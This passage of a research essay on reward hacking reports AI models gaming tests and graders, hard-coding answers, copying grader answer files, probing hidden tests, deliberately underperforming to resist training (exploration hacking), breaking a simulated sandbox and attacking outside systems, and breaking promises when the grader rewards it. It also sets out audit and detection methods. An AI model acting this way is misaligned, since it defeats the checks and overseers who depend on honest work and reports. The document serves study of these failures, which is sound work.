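| A line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance | 96% | 68% |

The sentence about acceptance didn't explain how to cheat, but it raised cheating more than the working cheat did. The comparison isn't exact, since the agents who saw the sentence worked alone and the others worked in teams. In the experiment with the unattributed cheat, crediting the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference, which fits the permission explanation poorly.

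Knowing how to cheat still mattered when agents had no permission to do it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. No correct program could pass the faulty test, so agents could still learn a way to pass it from a rejected cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks difficulty is unlikely to explain why the model didn't cheat, because it had working code in front of it and correctly identified the problem. The model almost certainly had little inclination to cheat, but 84 cases are too few to show how little. A model that cheated 1 percent of the time would have about a 43 percent chance of getting through all 84 without cheating, and a training run at that rate would sample the exploit within a few hundred rollouts.

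The timing of social influence matters too. Among agents that saw a teammate's warning about the faulty test, 20 percent cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record showed it had been accepted. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports a similar limit. One agent's admission of cheating could raise cheating among others and one honest agent could lower it, but peer messages had no effect on agents that had already decided.

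### After the first success

A policy that uses an exploit learns that it works. Roth and colleagues had three models each play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games, and repeated this 20 times for each model. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

The figures alone don't establish that one hack caused the next, although the researchers call hacking "addictive". If the model was already searching its files during a sequence of games, that sequence would be more likely to contain both a first hack and a second. The memory also held the route to the answer, so the model could repeat a hack without having to rediscover it.

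An experiment by Vaid addresses part of this objection by randomly assigning which agents saw a cheat. Each agent solved one problem while shown a record that either contained an accepted cheat or was empty, then solved a different problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70 percent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

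This weakens the earlier sampling formula's assumption that rollouts are independent. Suppose 256 agents in a training run share a record, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of inventing exploit B in a given round. The first use would still take about 390 rounds on average. If the others then copied it as readily as Vaid's agents did, about 240 would use it in the next round, before any change to the weights. Nobody in these experiments trained the agents on the results. Training would at first reinforce copying a visible exploit, and that may or may not make the policy more likely to invent one.

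### Inclination on other tasks

Cheating spread from the number puzzle to ordinary programming problems most clearly in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Khalifa and colleagues found cheating in 4 percent of its passing HumanEval solutions before they trained it and 41 percent afterwards. Models had learned from the puzzle to overrule the test, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the answers to visible tests, which they could already do before training. They must therefore have learned more than how to overrule a test.

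A much larger experiment changed a model's inclinations in a way that depends on the situation. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable in size to Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's environments they knew were hackable (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They then tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where another language model generated the result of every action. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's systems after describing them as real.

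Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack in the same tests. The trained model also seemed well behaved in evaluations with no clear grader and no way to earn reward through misconduct. The authors therefore describe it as seeking reward within the current task, and found no evidence that it sought to preserve itself or sabotage research.

Reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's skills, so capability may not have been constant. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several of its publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic attributes much of this to its review of training environments, which is plausible, though the experiment tested the effect of hackable environments and not of the review.

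An engineer who checks for this kind of spillover could therefore miss it by using only tests that mention no score.

However, a model's inclination to use one exploit can be a poor guide to its inclination to use another. In the games of Roth and colleagues, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60 percent of trials (each a series of three games) but tried to plant text in the opponent's prompt in only 5.7 percent. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer but exploited flaws in the game code in 28 percent of trials.

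Skill at the games didn't explain the overall exploit rates either. Without cheating, GPT-5.4 won 52.3 percent of its games and Grok 4.1 Fast won 50.7 percent, but GPT-5.4 used some exploit in 8.5 percent of trials and Grok in 28.5 percent. Grok might be better at finding exploits, which win rates in honest play don't measure.

### When a policy avoids a behaviour on purpose

So far a low inclination has looked like a habit or a response to instructions, but it could also be a strategy. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *Exploration Hacking*. They define *exploration hacking* as an agent strategically altering its exploration, the range of behaviours it tries, during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training. For example, a model might deliberately limit which behaviours it tries.

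Their formal definition starts from a set of target policies that the developer hopes training will reach. A policy outside that set is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions:

- *Systematic under-sampling*: on a non-negligible part of the training tasks, the policy produces the target behaviour so rarely that training gets almost no signal to move toward it.
- *Latent capability*: the policy could produce the behaviour. Either a prompt with a similar meaning makes it common, or a small change to the weights does.

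In exploration hacking, unlike reward hacking, the policy usually gives up reward instead of collecting it. For example, a model might conceal a dangerous skill while its developers use reinforcement learning to test whether it has that skill. In the three-factor formula, knowledge and capability are high, and the policy itself keeps inclination near zero.

Jang and colleagues built models that deliberately underperformed on selected tasks, and found that reinforcement learning could fail to bring the suppressed skill back, though fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples restored it quickly. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training, but they were less inclined to act on this reasoning. The evidence that a model can resist training in this way therefore comes from models that researchers built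 to do so.

If a policy deliberately keeps a behaviour improbable for the whole run, that behaviour is unreachable under the stated recipe and budget, because the reason for a low probability doesn't affect reachability. But the same skill becomes reachable when the recipe adds worked examples, without the policy first becoming more capable.

Staying below the sampling threshold is also difficult. To have a 95 percent chance of never producing a behaviour in 5.3 million rollouts, a policy must keep its rate to about 1 in 100 million per rollout. The weights change throughout the run, even when the policy trains on unrelated tasks, and under the latent-capability condition a small change can be enough to make the behaviour common. If the behaviour does occur a few times, it still might not be reinforced enough to become common.

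The same arithmetic applies to a model that avoids exploits because it follows its instructions. If the target set is the policies that exploit the task, such a model can satisfy both formal conditions, since neither depends on motive. Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest reports may be an example, but they are far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 100 million. Jang and colleagues offer their latent-capability conditions as heuristics and invite improvements.

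Why a model avoids an exploit affects what happens later. An honest model that is accidentally rewarded for cheating on other tasks might become less restrained and start using the exploit during training. A model that holds back strategically might resume the behaviour once it believes training is over. In that case, the exploit could remain unreachable for the entire training run and still be likely to appear after deployment.

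## How the reachable set changes as models get stronger

Prompts, documents and examples can bring an exploit within reach of a model whose skill stays the same. The next model a company trains will usually be more skilled, and it may also make more attempts, spend longer on each one, have more tools and reason more about how the grader works.

The table shows how each change would affect the three exploits in the date task if the tests and the checking function stayed the same. Each figure is the expected number of times a fixed policy would use the exploit in a million rollouts, or ten million in the third row. The underlying probabilities are invented, as before.

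| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| Every attempted exploit succeeds | 20,000 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Ten times as many rollouts | 200,000 | 100 | 0.00001 |
| Rollouts ten times as long, with ten times as many chances to notice B or C | 20,000 | 96 | 0.00001 |
| A new tool that reveals C's flaw in 1 rollout in 10,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| A search for weaknesses in the grader, after which the policy tries half of what it finds | 500,000 | 500,000 | 5 |

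The last row assumes that the search always turns up A and B and turns up C in 1 rollout in 10,000. (A rollout can use more than one exploit.)

Better execution, more rollouts and longer rollouts each make exploit C ten times more likely. All three together would still leave the odds against it at about 1,000 to 1, because almost no rollout discovers the flaw. A tool that finds flaws increases the likelihood more, and it increases most if the policy is also inclined to exploit them. Exploit B requires no new skill, but a deliberate search would increase its use from ten times to half of all rollouts.

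### Skill and sudden changes

Small gains in skill can make a large difference to an exploit with many steps, but they matter less for a simple one. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and all of them must succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the exploit about once in a million attempts. At 90 percent per step it will succeed 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 82 percent. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore look as if a new behaviour had suddenly appeared.

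*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early experiment on how reward exploitation changes with capability. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on these proxies and measured the true reward of each trained policy. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. As the networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

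One of the four was a traffic simulation like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, again with average speed as a proxy for commute time. Smaller networks merged a self-driving car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp.

Stopping a car is easier than merging it, so the smaller networks could presumably have stopped too. The larger ones may have been better at learning that stopping increased the reward. In the pandemic simulation, however, the larger network's strategy seemed to take more skill. It imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller network, which kept both illness and restrictions low on average. The proxy reward left out the political harm of imposing restrictions before the public could see any sign of an outbreak.

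Pan and colleagues also varied kinds of strength other than those above. More precise control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, better information about infections slightly lowered the true reward. Longer training on one Riverraid proxy raised the true reward and then lowered it, although that proxy is not among the five failures in their main results.

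The networks were small and trained from scratch, and the researchers chose the proxies because they were flawed. The experiment is good evidence that an environment can contain an exploit that only larger models use, and that results from smaller models may give little warning of it. It doesn't show how often this happens with language models.

### Longer attempts and more tools

A longer attempt gives a model more chances to come across an exploit, but it can also change the kind of work the model does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* links tasks into chains of up to seven, where each task uses the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five. They then levelled off or fell slightly.

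The exploit rate jumped when chains reached five tasks, whereas it would have risen smoothly if models had the same chance of exploiting every task. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks against something the model can't see, such as hidden data, so the model can no longer confirm its own work. The benchmark paper attributes the jump to this change in grading. Extrapolating from shorter chains would have underestimated the rate for five tasks.

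*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on much longer work. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

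The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in length, although length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more steps to revise their programs didn't remove the gap, and the worst gaps often grew.

Some of these programs were cheating. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs, which is exploit A on a large scale. But the gap also includes honest programs whose parts don't work together, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase on long tasks came from deliberate exploits.

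Tools can quickly change which exploits a policy can reach. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an exploit like those in Jain's audit, but this one appeared partway through a training run. Over a weekend of reinforcement learning, the company's Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose 20 percent, to about 64 percent. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The packaged file systems for the tasks still contained the projects' version histories, and the agent was searching them for the reference solutions.

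Those histories, and presumably the commands for reading them, were already there before the weekend. The policy then changed, so a check of the model's behaviour that found nothing wrong on Friday could have been out of date by Monday.

### From chance discovery to search

The sampling arithmetic assumes that a rollout finds an exploit by chance and training then reinforces it. A policy that reasons about its grader can do much of this within one rollout. It can read the grading code, guess what would pass and try it, even if it has never been rewarded for that exploit.

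*Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to extract certain records from a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. The model listed the task folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two calls. Among models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of runs with an exploit included an explicit justification, which often presented the exploit as an efficient way to finish the job.

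METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, saw a more elaborate search when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. Hidden tests would normally protect the date task from exploit A, because a model can't hard-code answers to tests it hasn't seen, but they protect it less if the model can work out what they contain.

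According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), OpenAI models carried out unauthorized attacks in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

A separate question is whether training makes models more likely to condition their behaviour on what they believe the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* and studied it at OpenAI and Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model's stated reasoning does not reliably reveal reward-seeking, because the model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them. The model may also not believe what researchers tell it about the grader in the prompt.

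The researchers therefore changed the beliefs by training. In one version of the experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents about two ways of writing a loop in Python:

1. The first copy read that the grader rewards the compact style, while another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the ordinary style.
2. The second copy read the reverse.
3. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers measured how often each used the compact style.

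The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's. It would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed the other authority, and zero for one that ignored both.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved versions of o3 from a capability-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The grader gap trended upward between the early and late versions, but the gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Honesty also came to depend more on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

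This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more responsive to its grader, but weaker evidence about which exploits a model can reach, because the model could read what the grader rewarded in the documents and didn't have to discover it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can also hack from habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward. Still, hacking and responsiveness to the grader seem to be related. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack had an average grader gap of 86 points in one comparison, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

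In the date task, reward-seeking alone would mostly affect A and B, which the policy can find easily once it looks for them. C would also require the skill to find a flaw that nobody has described.

### Do stronger models exploit more?

The most readily cited comparison comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward 0.6 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9 percent, given the same tasks and tools. The models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but all their later training differs. V3's relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

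Capability is a poor explanation for the 23-fold difference in exploiting, since V3 succeeded at 77.8 percent of the tasks and R1-Zero at 81.2 percent. R1-Zero may exploit more because reinforcement learning rewarded it for exploiting, because it reasons at greater length, or because V3 learned from worked examples to exploit less. The paper therefore calls the comparison observational. Two other models in the paper also had similar success rates but different exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5 percent of tasks with no detected exploits, while o3 succeeded at 87.9 percent and exploited 11.8 percent of the time.

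Exploits can also distort measurements of a model's strength. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
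| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and it thinks prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Anyone who plots exploiting against capability has to choose a row of this table first, and using the last row makes a model look stronger simply because it cheats more.

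Results across studies are mixed. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more in Cursor's audit, except among GPT models. More capable models also generally cheated more on a set of deliberately impossible coding tasks, except among Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend, with smaller gaps for stronger models.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, decline to infer a general effect of scale from differences in reward hacking between models, because those differences don't separate scale from training, prompting, architecture or the choice of tasks. They treat the DeepSeek pair as suggestive evidence about later training in one family of models. Their caution seems right, since the evidence supports particular ways stronger models can reach more exploits but doesn't let us predict the next model's exploit rate from its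 size or benchmark scores.

### How reach can shrink

The better a model is at a task, the less it gains by cheating. In the date task, an exploit's advantage over honest work is 0.2 for a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time and 0.01 for one that succeeds 99 percent. In the two-outcome derivation with a plain gradient, an exploit with the same starting probability would take 20 times as long to spread in the better policy. A more capable policy might therefore finish training before the exploit became common.

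In one Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded the network for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards generally rose with network size. Some networks did find a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without flying.

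A stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs that pass the visible tests by accident. This probably explains part of the trend in *SpecBench*, where all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones, as measured by a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates reward hacking, although some of it is probably ordinary incompetence.

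These advantages shrink on harder tasks, and developers tend to give stronger models harder ones. The harder tasks that raised exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* took a median of 23 tool calls to solve without an exploit, versus 12 for the standard ones. On the harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from zero to 1.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2 percent, though neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

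Training can also narrow the range of behaviours a policy tries. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, every trained model lost more solvable questions than it gained. An exploit could become unreachable in the same way if training reinforced honest solutions before the policy sampled the exploit. But their study counted correct answers, not exploits, and the ALFWorld results showed the opposite, so this effect is plausible but undemonstrated.

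Alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, can reduce a model's inclination to exploit rewards. Anthropic reports that environments designed for this purpose can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking, though its summary gives no figures. It also says it did not notice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack until late in that model's training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used exploits 3.9 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no detected exploits and a slightly higher success rate. Much else changed between the two models, so alignment training may explain only part of the difference.

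METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

### Does a stronger policy reach everything a weaker one did?

A stronger policy may not reach every exploit that a weaker one did. A company that tests only its strongest model could therefore miss exploits that its other models reach.

Most exploits that a weak model can carry out should also be within a strong model's ability. Extra time and tools only add options, because a policy can stop early or leave a tool unused. Extra attempts can't remove an exploit from what a fixed policy would sample. Greater skill usually preserves the ability to carry out simpler exploits, just as a good programmer can still hard-code ten answers if asked. This isn't guaranteed when the weights change, because a new model can be worse at particular things.

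The assumption is false for what a policy *does*. Suppose a new model always identifies replacing the checking function (exploit B) as an option but does it only once in 10 million rollouts, down from once in 100,000. The expected number of uses in a run of a million rollouts falls from 10 to 0.1. B goes from almost certain to appear to unlikely to appear, even though the new model identifies it more reliably and could carry it out whenever someone asked.

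The reachable set can therefore lose exploits as well as gain them. The new model might find C by searching. Its set would then contain an exploit the old model never reached and lack B, which the old model used. An engineer who fixed only the new model's exploits would leave B in place for any smaller model later trained in the same environment.

The measurements from real models don't yet establish how often exploits drop out of reach. The benchmark recorded no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, but that result is compatible with exploit rates of up to 1.3 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, a training run of a million rollouts would contain about 10,000 exploits. The results show that a more successful model can exploit less often, but a training run could still find every exploit on the list. A proper test would compare how often a weaker and a stronger policy use the same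 exploits, with enough rollouts to detect rates near one in a million.

### How fast models and environments change

The comparison so far has kept the environment fixed while the policy improves, but in practice companies are changing both. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

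The 10 percent figure therefore isn't a count of environments with exploits. It also covers only the problems the review caught. Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments go undetected and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic had already dealt with one case by changing both the policy and the environments. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

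The strongest available model changes quickly too. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead through June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. If an exploit-free claim named the strongest model at the time, a stronger one would typically overtake that model within two months.

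Most of these changes are small. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points every seven weeks. Two points is well within the uncertainty of a single model's score, and Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader. A year's growth is more substantial, somewhat larger than the 11-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

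## How to estimate what a policy can reach

A claim about one model can be out of date within months, so an auditor needs methods that are practical to repeat. The simplest is to sample rollouts from the policy and count the exploits.

### Counting exploits in a sample

Suppose an audit of 10,000 rollouts finds no exploits. If the true exploit rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. For an audit of n rollouts that finds no exploits, the bound is about 3/n.

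| Rollouts in the audit, none with an exploit | Highest rate still plausible | Exploits this allows in a run of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 60 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.05 |

Only the last audit would limit the chance of an exploit in the run to at most 5 percent, and it is 60 times as long as the run. Starting training and inspecting the rollouts would take less work, although by then training may have reinforced an exploit.

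The bound applies to the average rollout over the audit's mix of tasks. If 10,000 rollouts are divided evenly among 5,000 tasks, each task gets two, and two clean rollouts are compatible with an exploit rate of up to 78 percent on that task. The bound also applies only to the policy as it was before further training.

Counting still has an important advantage because an ordinary rollout combines the policy's knowledge, inclination and capability as a training run would, at least at the start. The other methods get more information from each rollout by changing or ignoring at least one of these three.

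### Extrapolating from the most exploit-prone tasks

Two tasks can both yield no exploits in a small sample even if the exploit rate is 1 in 1,000 on one and 1 in a billion on the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to predict what will happen in a larger sample. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled response shows a given behaviour. For the date task and others like it, the query would be the task and the behaviour would be a particular exploit.

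The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small sample.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of n queries.

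The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 tasks has an exploit rate of 1 in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 tasks should have a rate of about 1 in 49.

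Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a separate comparison, 86 percent of forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on samples of 900 were within a factor of ten.

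In most of these tests the behaviour was a fixed text, because one can directly calculate the probability a language model assigns to a fixed text, however small it is. An auditor can't do this for exploit B, which a policy could carry out in many ways over many turns. The auditor would have to estimate each task's rate from repeated rollouts, and if B never appeared there would be no scores to fit. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases.

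The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and the researchers tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. It forecasts what a fixed policy will do on more tasks, so an auditor would have to refit the line as training changed the policy. Someone also has to name the behaviour first, so the method can't be used for exploit C.

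### Probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied events that a sample would almost never contain. It tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's most likely next token after a random string of tokens. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, while the researchers used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities.

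"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution in which the output is more common, then weights each success to correct for how much more likely the new distribution made that input. *Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output, so it doesn't need to find an example. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both beat plain sampling.

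An auditor could try estimating the rate of exploit B by importance sampling, using a prompt that mentions the checking function. If the policy then uses B once in 1,000 rollouts, and the weights of those rollouts average 0.01, the estimated rate under the original prompt is 1 in 100,000. But the weight of a long rollout is a product of thousands of ratios, one per token, so a few unusual rollouts can dominate the estimate. Mentioning the checking function also doesn't help the auditor find exploit C.

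Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same problem and found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that triggered the rarest tokens, and so gave an estimate of zero. The main activation method tended to overestimate. Their alternative uses *multilevel splitting*, which treats a rare event as a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. At each level, it discards the samples furthest from the event, replaces them with varied copies of the rest, and raises the threshold.

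When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who worries more about missing an exploit than about making an unnecessary repair might reasonably prefer the older method.

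Splitting would suit exploit C if C took four steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The auditor could save the sandbox after each successful step and restart from there. At 10,000 rollouts per step, each step would succeed about ten times, and 40,000 rollouts would give a rough estimate of a one-in-a-trillion probability. But the auditor would have to recognize the first step as progress, which is hard without already knowing the exploit. Both studies also concern single tokens from tiny models, while a coding agent's rollout can run to hundreds of turns.

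### Asking for exploits

Telling the policy to look for exploits takes much less effort. Its answer mainly shows what it can do and gives little evidence of what it usually does, as the gap between EleutherAI's asked and unasked rates showed. In the date task, a competent coding model would probably suggest both A and B at once, without indicating that it uses A 2,000 times as often as B.

Asking a stronger model should produce a longer list of exploits, which is useful for repairs, but the policy about to be trained may not be able to reach some of them. Jones and colleagues raise a similar objection to any search that optimizes prompts or weights to produce a behaviour. The search can find examples too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place or stopping too soon.

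A policy may also fail to report what it could do. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that models often refused when told to hack a system of rules and find a loophole. The models almost never refused when asked to maximize a score under the same rules, even though their plans exploited loopholes. A policy that deliberately avoids a behaviour could also hide it when an auditor asks about it.

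### Training an adversary

Training a copy of the model to find exploits comes closer to what a real run would do. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains a copy called the Hacker against a fixed reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. A second network, the Auditor, learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker starts from the same model as the real training run and tries to maximize

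R + 0.5 ln A − 0.1 D,

where R is the proxy reward, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and D measures how far the Hacker has moved from the starting model. The last term confines the search to policies that an ordinary run might plausibly become.

The strength of that penalty affects which exploits the adversary can make common. If we ignore the Auditor and assume the date task is too hard to solve honestly, an exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0. With unlimited sampling, the best policy under a penalty of strength β then multiplies the exploit's starting odds by e^(1/β).

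| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Exploit B (from 1 in 100,000) | Exploit C (from 1 in a trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 18 percent of rollouts | 1 in 45 million |
| 0.05 | 485 million | Nearly all rollouts | 1 in 2,000 |

An adversary with a stronger penalty than the real run could therefore miss exploits that the real run would come to favour. The paper in fact uses 0.1 for the Hacker and 0.05 for the later training that the Auditor guides. (The table is our own idealized calculation.)

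Some evidence suggests that an adversary can find many of the weaknesses that training would exploit. Llama 3.1 8B gamed the tests in 56.9 percent of coding answers after ordinary training, and in 43.7 percent when training penalized movement from the starting model. When the researchers first retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, the rate was 32.3 percent. The remaining gaming could come from exploits the Hacker missed, or from exploits it found but retraining failed to fix.

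The Hacker's own exploit rate is a poor estimate of an ordinary policy's, because the Hacker's objective rewards answers that escape the Auditor. The objective also affects how much the Hacker finds. The paper reports a verified exploit yield of 0.71 (presumably the share of the Hacker's candidate exploits that further checks confirmed). An objective that instead multiplied the reward by the Auditor's confidence lowered the yield to 0.44, because it led the Hacker toward good answers.

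The Auditor needs access to a reward model's internal activations. The date task's checking function is ordinary code with no activations, so the method would need another kind of detector for that task.

### Warning signs during training

An auditor can also watch for changes in the model before exploits become common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such changes, which they call PRIME after the initials of the title. Their main experiments trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three planted exploits:

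- an object that reports being equal to anything
- a command that ends the program early
- a configuration file that can alter the tests.

A complete set of tests, which training never used, showed whether each program really worked.

At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs, which passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. For each program, they asked the model whether it solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

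On average across runs, the score passed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25 percent of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations, began about 40 steps later, near step 164. The score also gave information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not. Among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with hack rates under 5 percent, those with low scores had an average hack rate of 5 percent after 20 more steps, while those with high scores averaged 37 percent.

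A further experiment shows that a simple count of hacks can miss exploits that a policy has almost stopped using but can quickly return to. At about step 180, the researchers switched a model's reward to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they switched back to the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

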